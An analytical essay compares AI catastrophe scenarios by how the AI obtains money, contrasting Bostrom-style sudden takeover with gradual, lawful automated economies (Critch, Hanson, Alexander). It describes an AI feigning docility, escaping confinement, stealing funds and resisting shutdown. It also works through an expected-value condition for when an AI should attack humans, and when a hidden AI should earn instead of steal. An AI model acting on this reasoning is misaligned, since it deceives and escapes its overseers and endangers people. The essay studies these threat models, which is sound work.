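# Why AI takeover stories feature theft and gradual-failure stories feature lawful business

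## Two kinds of AI catastrophe story and the terms for comparing them

Philosophers, computer scientists and forecasters have written many scenarios in which humanity loses control of its future to artificial intelligence (AI). One difference between these scenarios is how the AI gets money. To change the world, an AI system needs computers, equipment and usually some human help, and somebody has to pay for them. In stories of sudden takeover, the system often gets its first funds by hacking or stealing. In stories of gradual failure, AI systems mostly grow rich as businesses do, by selling things people want.

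Here is a sudden takeover in four sentences:

> A laboratory trains an AI system that becomes far more capable than its developers within days. The system copies itself to outside computers before anyone notices that its goals differ from the developers'. It owns nothing, so it breaks into financial accounts and spends the money on hardware and hired help. By the time investigators trace the thefts, the system can defeat anyone who opposes it.

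And a gradual failure:

> Over several years, companies hand their management to AI software because rivals that have done so sell better goods at lower prices. The automated firms win their customers lawfully and trade more and more with one another. People keep buying from them and slowly lose the ability to direct them or do without them. When the firms start to use up land and water that humans need, nobody can stop them.

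The escaped system is based on the takeover scenario in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, although Bostrom's system may also earn its money instead of stealing it. The automated firms come from Andrew Critch's 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which calls them a "production web", a network of companies that can operate without outside input. The two stories end in much the same way, so their endings cannot explain why one opens with a crime and the other with a sale. Presumably, a system clever enough to rob banks could also run a good business, and theft would be possible for a firm whose only goal is output.

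Several writers distinguish between the two kinds of story, though not always in the same way. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science for policymakers, separates "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely too heavily on AI. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts an abrupt, large "decisive" catastrophe with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a trigger causes it to collapse.

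Kasirzadeh illustrates her accumulative story with a scenario set in 2040, in which criminals break into household devices, and networks of hijacked machines attack power grids. Critch's production web has no such disorder and works smoothly for years. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) likewise describes humans losing influence through the ordinary development of current trends and incentives, without openly hostile AI. "Gradual" therefore refers to pace, and a gradual story need not be lawful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a wider range of loss-of-control scenarios, from one system to many and from accidental to intentional.

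### Misalignment and the need for resources

A misaligned AI is a system whose goals differ from what its developers or users want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways training can produce one. First, developers may reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers more accurate. Second, a system may learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers taught an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

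Misalignment alone does not explain why a system would want money, so writers rely on the instrumental convergence thesis. As Kasirzadeh summarises it, very different final goals tend to share sub-goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. Bostrom's well-known example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would have a reason to gather every resource within reach. The thesis gives a reason to expect a system to acquire resources but does not specify whether it would earn, buy or steal them, so each author has to decide.

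The word "misaligned" also describes the automated firms less well than it describes the escaped system. A firm whose software maximises production may be doing exactly what its owners asked for. It would then count as misaligned only under a wider definition, such as the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which allows for conflict with the intentions of society as a whole. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that the literature tends to discuss loss of control together with misalignment, although AI could cause humans to lose control in many other ways.

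### Lawful, visible and harmful

Three questions about how an AI system gains wealth are easy to confuse: whether it is legal, whether outsiders can see it, and whether it hurts anyone.

Suppose a bottling plant pumps as much groundwater as its permit allows, and the wells on neighbouring farms run dry. The plant has broken no law, but the farmers are worse off. Economists call such a cost an externality because it falls on people outside the transaction. Now suppose a program runs a calculation on an idle university computer for one minute without permission. That is an offence in most countries, though the university loses only a trivial amount of electricity.

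How visible an action is doesn't depend on whether it is lawful or harmful. Extortion is a crime, but the victim has to know about it in order to pay. A company can legally keep its strategy and most of its contracts private.

The production web is lawful, hard to see into and eventually lethal. In Critch's story, the companies settle their accounts in digital currencies that leave regulators little to audit. Nobody can make a legal case against them, because competition law relies on the consumer welfare standard, which tests whether buyers are worse off, and these buyers get wonderful goods at very low prices. In one version, countries with strict rules fall behind economically and loosen them. The companies' success thus changes the law, which is a reason not to treat the law as a fixed boundary in a story that lasts for decades.

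A lawful route to wealth uses work, trade, investment or delegation that the law allows, whatever the motive or result. An illicit route uses theft, fraud, extortion or unauthorised use of computers. A misaligned system that does honest paid work while it waits for a chance to seize power is on the lawful route until it commits its first offence. Published classifications can omit this distinction. Chin compares six catastrophic risks on seven dimensions, including intent, the number of agents and whether the harm spills over to outsiders, but none of the seven covers whether the acts along the way were legal.

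### Five questions to put to every story

Five questions bring out what an author has assumed. The two sketches answer them very differently.

| Question | The escaped system | The automated firms |
|---|---|---|
| What does the AI start with? | No money and no legal standing | Customers, capital and the trust of managers |
| How far ahead is it? | Far beyond every opponent | Somewhat cheaper and faster than rival firms |
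| Does it plan? | Yes, it plans to take over | Each firm plans its business; none has to plan a takeover |
| How many comparable systems exist? | None | Many |
| How soon must it act? | Before its developers catch it | No deadline |

A system's starting position is the money, equipment, permissions and trust it already has when its interests diverge from those of humans. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three features of a system's surroundings that are useful for assessing this position: the criticality of the systems it works with, such as energy grids or financial systems; its access, for example to the internet or cloud computing; and its permissions, such as to make payments or open accounts. An AI that manages a company's treasury can order hardware and pay the invoice. A copy that has escaped to a rented server has no employer and no proof of identity, so much of the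 lawful economy is closed to it unless it finds a person or firm to act on its behalf.

The capability gap is the distance between an AI system and the humans, institutions and other AI systems that could oppose it. A large enough gap can give one actor a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead sufficient for complete world domination. The capability this requires changes over time. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology capable of dominating the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, adds that great capability does not guarantee such an advantage. The copies of an AI program could together outdo all of humanity, but if different people controlled different copies, no single actor would dominate.

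Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who contributed to Grace's discussion, estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That comes to ten trillion dollars, which he conceded was still only a modest fraction of world output. Another participant objected that a project could steal instead of producing, and that if it stole faster than the world economy grew, it could eventually dominate that economy. Christiano answered that this works only if the project is better at theft than the rest of the world. He thought AI was better suited to production than to conflict, and that a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with large-scale theft. He allowed one important exception, a rapid jump in capability that caught the world unprepared.

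Christiano's answer seems right for the case he calculates, which is dominating the world. An AI that steals still needs a capability lead, but in attack and concealment rather than production. Stealing enough to rent some computers takes a far smaller lead, and in takeover stories the AI often steals to get that first modest sum.

Whether the system plans is a question of agency, the degree to which it has large-scale goals and carries out long plans to reach them. Agency is distinct from intelligence because a system could answer hard questions brilliantly without pursuing any goal. Some analysts therefore look for a combination of traits. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such threat models, cites one that locates the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. The scale of the plan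 matters too, since software that schedules a factory's deliveries for the next year is planning but may have no goal beyond the factory.

Unipolar scenarios have one dominant AI system or project, while multipolar scenarios have several of similar power. The distinction depends on the number of independent actors, so a thousand copies working together for a single goal make a unipolar world. Multipolar worlds create competitive pressure, which is the incentive to deploy AI, or to give it more control, to avoid falling behind rivals. In the production web, this pressure plays much of the causal role that a scheming machine plays in a takeover story, because firms that hesitate to automate lose business to firms that do not. Rivals may also make theft harder, since the victims would have capable AI systems guarding their own accounts. Critch treats polarity and speed as separate axes and tells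 both slow and fast multipolar stories.

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to something much greater. A fast takeoff is a sudden jump in capability; a slow one is incremental growth, usually over years, while AI is in wide use. Bostrom defined fast as minutes to days and slow as decades or centuries, so he would have called much of what later writers call slow "moderate." Takeoff speed is related to the deadline a system faces but doesn't determine it. Even in a slow takeoff, a misaligned system has little time if its developers intend to retrain or replace it next month.

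*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that fast stories need intelligence to speed up progress enormously and the whole process to take little calendar time. In the physical world, the first can happen without the second, because even a brilliant experimenter has to wait for the experiment to finish. The paper makes an exception for digital domains, where tests run quickly. If that is correct, a system trying to act quickly has good reason to seek its first money on computer networks before turning to factories. Both theft and lawful trading are possible online, so the need for speed alone doesn't determine which it would choose.

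### Scenarios are not forecasts

A scenario describes how something could happen, and a forecast gives its probability. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, compare AI scenarios with the contingencies that defence planners prepare for. Planners work on a case because it is plausible and would matter a great deal, without waiting for agreement on its probability. Kasirzadeh also avoids predicting dates. The time axis in her diagram of the decisive and accumulative pathways has no units because she means the diagram to show only the shape of events.

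In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) judges gradual scenarios partly as forecasts and finds them unlikely, arguing that they leave out the conflict and resistance AI would provoke. This is a serious objection to the scenarios as predictions, but a weaker one to the claim that competition could push humans out of economic decisions if nobody resisted.

For the same reason, the number of thefts in takeover stories is no evidence of how likely AI systems are to steal. If nine stories in ten included a theft, that would only reflect the choices of ten authors, several of whom had read one another. An author whose AI system starts with no money needs a way for it to get some, and a theft takes far fewer words to describe than a business. Detail can also mislead, because each added detail makes a story easier to picture but, if anything, less probable. An AI takeover that follows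 a bank robbery, for example, cannot be more likely than an AI takeover by any means.

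## 2008 to 2014: One superior system that steals or earns its way to power

The best-known takeover stories go back to a few texts by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Steve Omohundro, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. These writers wanted to know what a machine far more intelligent than any human could do, and they mentioned money only where the argument needed it. Their texts include both theft and honest work, and the takeover plots would end the same way with either.

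### A mind with little use for money

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, written for a book published in 2008, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2006) argues against the idea that intelligence is no match for money. He thinks people who believe this are comparing a starving professor with a billionaire chief executive, when they should be comparing humans with mice, which have no money. Humans invented money, just as they invented guns, and he argues that nobody studying early humans could have predicted either. A much more intelligent machine might likewise invent its own means of getting what it wants, so a lack of money would be a poor guide to its prospects.

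Yudkowsky also sorted the ways people picture such a machine. Some picture a human genius, who would patent inventions, make money on the stock market or lead a political bloc. Others picture a civilisation from the far future, or a more intelligent species whose methods humans would understand no better than a wolf understands a gun. He called all three pictures unreliable, but he thought the first, which includes the AI that gets rich by trading shares, was the most common in popular futurism and made the danger look too mild.

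Yudkowsky's own reasoning starts from the claim that physics allows a brain to run a million times as fast as a human one. Such a brain would do a year of thinking every 31 seconds, and in a week it would have more than 19,000 years to plan. The outside world would seem almost motionless to it, so it would most urgently need fast machinery of its own. He suggested molecular nanotechnology, tiny machines that build things from individual atoms and can copy themselves.

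In the five-step version that Bostrom reproduced in 2014, the AI designs biological molecules, orders them from commercial laboratories and finds a person to mix them. That person could be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled". The three methods are interchangeable in this plan, and none of the five steps covers how the AI gets the money to pay the laboratories. Yudkowsky added that once the AI has its nanotechnology, it need not bother with blackmail or "subtle economic coercion".

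Yudkowsky gave the other kind of catastrophe a single sentence in the same chapter. If there were many AI systems about as capable as human geniuses, they might come to dominate the world economically and use their control for goals that humans would find worthless. He thought AI was unlikely to cross the vast distance from an amoeba to a human and then stop at the level of genius. He, at least, chose which catastrophe to focus on according to how far he expected AI to surpass humans.

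### When to trade and when to take

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm. Omohundro gave a talk on the paper in March 2008 and posted the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). His example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He said that unless its designers took great care, the robot would break into other machines to copy itself, steal resources, and resist being switched off.

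The argument borrows from economics. Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. If its preferences are inconsistent, it will waste resources, and others can exploit it. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can drive in circles forever without ending up better off. A system that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove such flaws, including those that no competitor has found yet. If it removes them all, it becomes a rational economic agent, which gives every outcome a value and picks the action with the highest expected value. More resources help with almost any goal, including chess. Unless its designers have added something to that goal, a chess-playing robot gives no weight to anyone harmed when it acquires them.

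A "rational economic agent" may steal as well as trade. On this account, the robot steals when stealing uses fewer resources than buying, and others can change its behaviour by making theft less worthwhile. Omohundro mentioned one way to do so, which he credited to Shulman. An agent in a conflict can adopt a desire for revenge, even at a loss to itself, and let its opponents know, which gives them a reason to leave it alone.

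Omohundro had described a more orderly arrangement at Stanford in October 2007, in an answer that a member of Grace's reading group later transcribed. Many AI systems and humans would live under a kind of constitution. Humans would probably think too slowly to monitor the AI systems, so the systems would monitor one another, and all of them would have an interest in stopping lawbreakers. Omohundro hoped that the systems would also want to obey the law. Even a system that didn't would have good reason to pay for its hardware if its neighbours were strong enough to punish it. This deterrent would not work on a system with no equals.

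*AI prediction case study 5*, by Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, assesses Omohundro's argument as a prediction and classes it as based on philosophical argument and expert judgement. The argument describes what an ideal agent would do, and in 2008 nobody had a system capable enough to test it on.

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, took up a case in between, an AI that could plausibly threaten humanity but could not be confident of winning. Whether it attacks depends on how it values three outcomes: cooperation (C), aggression that succeeds (S) and aggression that fails (F). If p is the probability of success, aggression has the higher expected value only when

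p × S + (1 − p) × F > C, or equivalently p > (C − F) / (S − F).

Whether a system should attack depends heavily on what it wants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that success is worth 100 and failure 0. A system that wants only enough electricity to run one data centre might value a peaceful bargain at 95, since humans could easily supply that much. It should attack only if its chance of winning is above 95 per cent. A system that wants all the matter it can reach might value the same bargain at 1, so it should attack if its chance of winning is above 1 per cent.

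Bostrom later argued that an AI may be more willing than people to gamble with its resources. People will not usually stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, because a second fortune is worth less to them than the first, whereas an AI may value every additional unit of resources equally.

Shulman concluded that weaker systems are less threatening because they are less likely to win and have less motive to fight, presumably since they still need things that humans can provide. He suggested that if nobody could build reliably safe AI, developers might still lower the risk by building systems whose demands are easy to meet. Humans could also make credible commitments that narrow the difference between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it could get by force. This is the period's most explicit account of when an AI would trade, and in it an AI trades when it might lose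 a fight.

### Six superpowers

In Chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers whether a digital agent that wanted to take control of the world could do it. The AI he describes cannot lose, or at least not for long. He does not measure its ability with anything like IQ, because nobody would know what an agent with a score of 6,455 could do. Instead, he lists six strategically important tasks and calls outstanding ability at any of them a superpower.

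| Superpower | What an AI could do with it |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Make itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Achieve distant goals and overcome intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Recruit human helpers, persuade its keepers to release it, influence states and organisations |
| Hacking | Take over computers, escape confinement, steal money, hijack infrastructure |
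| Technology research | Create military force, surveillance systems and automated space colonies |
| Economic productivity | Generate wealth to buy influence, services and hardware |

Lawful earning was one of the AI's options from the beginning, though readers of the book may remember only the hacking. Bostrom lists economic productivity alongside hacking, with a purpose of its own, and in the takeover scenario he writes that the AI might engage in "licit or illicit economic activity" to raise funds.

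Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, as Grace (2014) explains in *Superintelligence 8*, another instalment of her reading group. An AI that could rob any particular bank would not have the hacking superpower if the world's defenders together could stop it. An AI with the economic superpower would have to out-produce everyone else combined. An AI could pay for a few servers without having either superpower.

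Bostrom thought that a full superintelligence would have all six superpowers, and that a system with only one might use it to acquire the others. He was less sure whether a system could have only some of them for long. One of his examples is a large collection of human-like minds that has the economic superpower but lacks the strategizing one. This resembles an economy of automated firms that is richer than all its competitors but has no plan for the world. He gives the example one sentence before turning to his main scenario, in which one machine has all six.

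### What the money is for

The scenario has four phases, and money matters in only one of them.

In the pre-criticality phase, scientists build a "seed AI", a system able to improve its own intelligence. Human programmers do most of the work at first. The project presumably pays for the computers and salaries, and the AI needs no money of its own.

Next comes recursive self-improvement, in which the AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers are, and each improvement makes it better at producing the next. Bostrom describes no purchases here. His diagram of the scenario puts economic productivity in parentheses, the only superpower he marks this way, so he evidently regarded it as optional for the AI.

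Money becomes useful in the covert preparation phase, when the AI has a long-term plan and hides it, perhaps by pretending to be docile and less intelligent than it is. If its developers have confined it to an isolated computer, it gets out by persuasion or hacking. It can then spread to other machines and use any funds it raises to buy computing power and data. It also needs a way to act in the physical world, and Bostrom gives three. The AI could take direct control of robots and automated laboratories, persuade people to help, or acquire financial assets online and pay for services and influence. Any one of these would be enough, so it could manage without money.

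Overt implementation begins when the AI is strong enough to stop hiding. It may start by killing everyone with a weapon it has prepared in secret. If it is certain that humans cannot interfere, it may instead cover the Earth's surface with power plants and computing facilities within days or weeks, destroying the human habitat as a side effect. By this time it has its own factories and buys nothing. Bostrom also considers an AI that gains power by hijacking political processes or subtly manipulating financial markets, but he says such routes may be "unnecessarily slow" because they move at the pace of human minds and bodies, while the AI's machinery could work at the speed of molecules.

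The choice between earning and stealing matters little to Bostrom because the money only has to last until the AI has better technology than anyone else. Whether the AI spends a month translating documents for pay or empties somebody's account in an afternoon, it then places the same order with the same laboratory, and the rest of the story is the same. Bostrom writes that a superintelligence's power "resides in its brain, not its hands", and that a single compliant human helper would probably be enough to complete the preparations. He lists trends that might speed up the process, including cloud computing, electronic payments and digitised financial assets, but doubts that any of them would make a difference in the end.

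He also warns readers not to fixate on the details, which he offers only as illustration. A superintelligence would probably think of a better plan, so a human-invented scenario gives only a lower limit on how fast a takeover could be.

### Why the choice stays unimportant

Several assumptions make the plot much the same whether the AI steals or earns its money, and the most important is that the AI is far more capable than humans. Bostrom suggests thinking of a superintelligence as smart compared with us in the way that an average human is smart compared with a beetle or a worm. With that large a lead, the AI gets from its first purchase to its own factories before a detective could trace a theft or a tax inspector could question who works at its new company.

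Bostrom also supposes that the AI has no peers yet, and leaves worlds with many powerful systems to a later chapter. Peers would make theft harder to commit and honest work harder to get, since some of them would be bidding for the same translation jobs.

Bostrom assumes that the AI wants to seize power and postpones the question of how it might come to want that. Earning money is a step toward takeover only if the AI already has that goal. An AI that sold translations with no larger purpose would just be running a translation business. Bostrom's AI is also a single unified agent, so unlike human conspirators, it doesn't have to worry that a smaller group of insiders will overthrow it once it has won.

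The AI needs to raise money only because it begins as "mere software". Bostrom could have left out this step if the AI had already been running a bank when its goals diverged from those of its owners.

The effect of needing to stay hidden is harder to assess. An AI in hiding would struggle to register a company, but a theft victim is more likely than a satisfied customer to call the police. Shulman's comparison, which he meant for open conflict with humanity, is useful here too. A failed theft could expose the AI and lose it everything it hopes to achieve, while a successful one would bring in money it could have earned a few weeks later. A patient AI that can find work should probably work instead of stealing. Theft becomes the better choice if no employer or bank will deal with the AI, or if its developers are about to replace it.

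Some readers made much the same argument at the time. *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* (Grace, 2014) asked the public how an AI on an internet-connected computer could gain control of substantial physical resources, using technology that scientists expected within 15 years. One commenter proposed that it get them "entirely legitimately", by running a very successful business. He imagined that Google's founders had first built an AI, which then invented their search algorithm and business model. He admitted that this would be slow, but argued that an AI that expected humans to destroy it if they discovered it would prefer a careful plan to a quick and risky one. Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated a related case in 2008, in which a firm's costs fall so low that it can dominate most industries.

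Critics replied that governments have laws against monopolies and that a chief executive has only the powers of the role. One wrote that an AI chief executive could negotiate a merger but could not tell its scientists to start mass-producing nerve gas. The proposal's defenders answered that a company like Google could buy robot manufacturers without explaining why, and that journalists would suggest plausible reasons for the purchases.

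In a similar exchange under *Superintelligence 8*, one participant feared an AI that could only trade shares but did it so well that it collected trillions of dollars. Another replied that the world would close its stock markets, or make buyers turn up in person and sign on paper, rather than tolerate such dominance.

### Does more intelligence bring more power?

All of this assumes that an AI with enough intelligence can get the technology. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, questioned that in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book. He objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis answered that the much larger increase before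 humans appeared had not produced such dominance. Bostrom also compared a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse. Davis asked whether the right comparison might be an elephant and a mouse, since mice get along perfectly well even though elephants have vastly bigger brains.

He also argued that greater speed only saves time, since a slow machine can do whatever a machine ten times as fast can do if its users wait ten times as long. And he thought Bostrom treated superintelligence as something close to omnipotent, as if it could easily outwit eight billion people who didn't want to be exterminated.

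The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Davis was attacking stronger claims than Bostrom had made. Bostrom never wrote that intelligence could be infinite or that it could make a machine omnipotent. The reply is fair, but it doesn't answer Davis's elephant example. An AI would still need a great deal of power to do what Bostrom describes, even if it fell well short of omnipotence.

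Chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* contains a better reply. Bostrom's six superpowers are abilities to get particular things done, such as inventing weapons or winning people over, and he measures them against everyone else's abilities combined. Elephants have large brains but none of these superpowers. A machine that had all six would be powerful by definition, whatever the size of its "brain", so the dispute is over whether AI developers, or the AI itself, could produce such a machine. Speed matters too, because defenders who have only a week can't make up for slower thinking by taking ten times as long.

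Humans 20,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today but very little of their power. One participant in Grace's discussion attributed the difference to accumulated culture and knowledge, and concluded that intelligence alone does not bring extreme power. Another pointed out that Stone Age humans had still spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. The first participant's point partly supports Davis, but an AI would not have to spend 20,000 years accumulating knowledge, because it could start by learning what humans have already written down.

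These replies make it reasonable to think that a sufficiently capable AI could become very powerful, but they do much less to show that it could do so in a week. Physical experiments still take time. If the AI needed ten years, it would have to pay for rent, wages and equipment throughout, so its source of income would matter a good deal. If each theft carried an independent 1 per cent risk of exposure, a hundred thefts would carry a risk of about 63 per cent. A business usually becomes safer with age, as it gains regular customers and a credit record. An AI therefore has more reason to earn money lawfully if it needs longer to turn its intelligence into technology.

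## 2008 to 2019: Many AI systems competing in lawful markets

Takeover stories depend on one AI system becoming far more capable than the rest of the world. In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated whether that could happen. MIRI published their blog posts in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* ("foom" is slang for a sudden burst of self-improvement). The two disagreed about whether growth happens inside a single project that improves itself or across an economy whose parts trade with and copy one another.

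Hanson began with an imaginary start-up called UberTool. Its founders have a set of tools that help improve one another, and they want investors to pay for many rounds of private improvement. They may sell a few minor patents, but they keep the important advances secret until their costs are low enough for them to dominate most industries. Hanson described this as a plan to "take over the world", though it involves only ordinary business. Yudkowsky said he would distrust an UberTool that talked about return on investment, because he would expect people who believed in such a tool to act differently.

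Hanson then compared UberTool with the real team led by Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. Engelbart saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing. The team did not take over anything. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and then dispersed. Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team working on AI should do any better.

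He also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. Leaks narrow the gap because rivals copy what works. Interdependence also narrows it, since a leading firm that buys parts from others makes its suppliers richer. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it. One addition was how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its next round of improvement, which he thought helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Another was whether a competitor can keep a resource for itself. His example was an AI that takes over poorly defended computers on the internet and then defends them against other AI systems, which is an illicit way to keep rivals from catching up.

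In *Total Nano Domination*, one of his posts in the debate, Yudkowsky argued that a project with advanced nanotechnology might not need the outside economy for energy or raw materials. Hanson later wrote that the ability to make almost anything depends on the price of inputs, which in turn depends on the entire world economy. On that view, a project needs income for as long as it grows, unlike Bostrom's AI, which soon has its own factories. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson described the scenario he doubted as one in which an AI and a small team start with resources that are "tiny on a global scale". Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*.

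### Law instead of shared values

Hanson expected many capable machines that trade, so he worried less than Yudkowsky about what they would want. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) he asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. Most would look for a place that rewarded their skills, sold things they liked at low prices and protected them from violence and theft, and few would study surveys of the inhabitants' values. Hanson applies the same test to robots. If robots get what they want mainly by trade, their wants hardly matter. As long as robots are not vastly more capable than humans, people should want them to be productive and to settle disputes by a law that both sides accept.

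Once robots are vastly more capable, people will have few skills to sell. Hanson compared this to choosing a country to retire in, where the most important thing is that the locals respect a retiree's property. He thought human savings could buy a comfortable, if not central, place in that rich world, provided the robots kept peace with humans under the same law they used among themselves.

*Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010) is Hanson's reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had argued that humans could not expect to survive in the long run under a powerful AI that was merely neutral about their existence. Hanson saw three possible reasons to fear robots. The first, fear of strangers, made sense for our distant ancestors, but people have since learned to live with strangers through trade, contracts, law and treaties. The second is that richer beings may outbid humans for scarce goods,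 such as houses with a sea view. Horses fared far worse when cars arrived, because most could no longer earn their keep. Hanson thought modest savings and secure property rights would protect people's descendants from that fate. He took the third fear, war and theft, seriously, and proposed better ways to make commitments and monitor important acts, along with institutions that treat humans and robots alike.

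This makes a good case that machines can live peacefully with humans without loving them, but it relies on the law continuing to cover humans when they are the weakest party. Machines could honour contracts with one another and still exclude humans, much as European settlers upheld property law among themselves while taking land from indigenous peoples. Hanson's advice to share institutions would help, since a court that voids one group's property titles gives other owners reason to worry about theirs. It would help less if the machines could easily treat human owners as a separate class. One commenter on *Prefer Law to Values* added that the law must also prevent any one party from gaining too much power.

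### Wages, capital and competition

In the chapter of *Superintelligence* on multipolar scenarios, Bostrom used horses to warn about the economics of a world of many competing AI systems. Carriages and ploughs made horses more useful, and the number of horses grew. Then cars and tractors replaced horses, and their population in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million in the early 1950s. A machine that can do everything a worker does competes with that worker as tractors competed with horses. If anyone can copy the machine cheaply, employers will pay a human no more than a copy costs to run, which may be less than a person needs to live on. A few jobs would survive because customers prefer a human to do them.

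People could still live on income from capital. Owners of capital have long received roughly 30 per cent of the world's income, and if machines did all the work, they would receive nearly all of it. Suppose someone's investments earn 1 per cent of today's average wage and the economy then grows a thousandfold. If she keeps the same share of total income, she will earn ten times today's average wage without working. Somebody with no investments would have to rely on charity or the state.

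Competition would also change the AIs themselves. An AI worker that spends part of its day on something unprofitable costs more than one that doesn't, so employers would copy the cheaper one. Bostrom feared that this could eventually eliminate play, art and even consciousness, if they proved unprofitable. He called the extreme case "a Disneyland without children", a society with economic miracles and nobody there to enjoy them. This could happen without anyone committing a crime or planning it. Bostrom also thought such a world might not stay multipolar, since a technical breakthrough or a treaty could still put one power in charge.

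### Steel, robots and the owners of the ore

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an economy that leaves humans out. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor hopes to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys the car to take her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, raising its profits each time. Later, an investment fund run by an algorithm buys the company, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could go on building mines, railways and factories that were of no use to any person.

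Alexander answers the objection that companies ultimately need human customers by describing two firms that could keep trading and growing even if no human wanted their products. One buys steel and makes mining robots, and the other buys mining robots and produces steel. Each sells its product for money, or for the other firm's product if the price is low enough. Suppose a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and digs up enough ore for 30 tonnes before it wears out. Each generation of robots can then supply the steel for a generation three times as large, so one robot leads to 59,049 after ten generations.

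Alexander doubted that anyone would set up such a loop on purpose, because the first companies must sell to humans, later ones must sell to companies that serve humans, and no customer is asking for a closed loop. The first investors are also human, so he expected people to remain the "stockholders of last resort". A loop could still form by accident, and he cited two pricing algorithms that together pushed the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. Companies' purposes might also drift. A mine may end up serving nobody if a hundred layers of companies stand between it and the nearest human customer, and each serves the next slightly badly.

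The economist Robert Murphy argued in *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016) that Alexander had overlooked who owns the ore. The example works only if nobody owns the mines, or if one of the two firms does. If humans own them, the robots cannot multiply without human approval. In the numerical example, the tenth generation would need ore for almost 1.8 million tonnes of steel, and the owners could refuse to sell any of it. Where nobody owns the raw material, as in space, Murphy compared the problem to overgrazing on public land and proposed the same solution, assigning property rights.

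A commenter asked why efficient robots couldn't buy all the land and raw materials they needed. Murphy replied with an analogy to slavery, saying that robots have owners and that an owner who frees them has made a choice, so the outcome is no accident. When asked what would happen if the robots stopped respecting human property, Murphy conceded that somebody might build a robot that kills everyone, but said that this would not be an ascended economy.

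Both men assume that the machines respect ownership, but they disagree about whether ownership gives people control. Murphy thinks it does, because nobody can use the ore without the owner's consent. In Alexander's story, people may own a fund that owns another fund that owns the mine, while software makes every decision about the ore. Murphy is right that the loop cannot start without human consent, but people might give it one profitable sale at a time, and after selling the last mine they would have nothing left to withhold. Leasing the ore would be safer, at least if they understood the terms.

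Alexander did not expect automated companies to stay within the law, or the law to restrain them much. A government could ban a ride-hailing company, but a programmer might replace it with an app that took payment in bitcoin and offered a bounty to anyone who ran it. The authorities would have to arrest every driver and passenger to stop it. A company that had to obey local rules would search for loopholes, and smarter companies would find more. He predicted that some companies would hack the stock market to raise their own share prices. His most hopeful suggestion, which resembled Hanson's, was that the companies might set up a rule of law among themselves to protect economic growth.

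Alexander thought none of this was likely, because he expected superintelligence to emerge in a laboratory before anyone had time to build an economy around it. His scenario assumed this would not happen.

### A measure of slow takeoff

Christiano thought the economy would have time to change. In 2018 he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. At 3 per cent, doubling takes more than 23 years, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be far faster than any growth the world economy has known. He expected a slow takeoff because people can usually build a crude version of an invention before a good one, and a crude general AI would already be very valuable.

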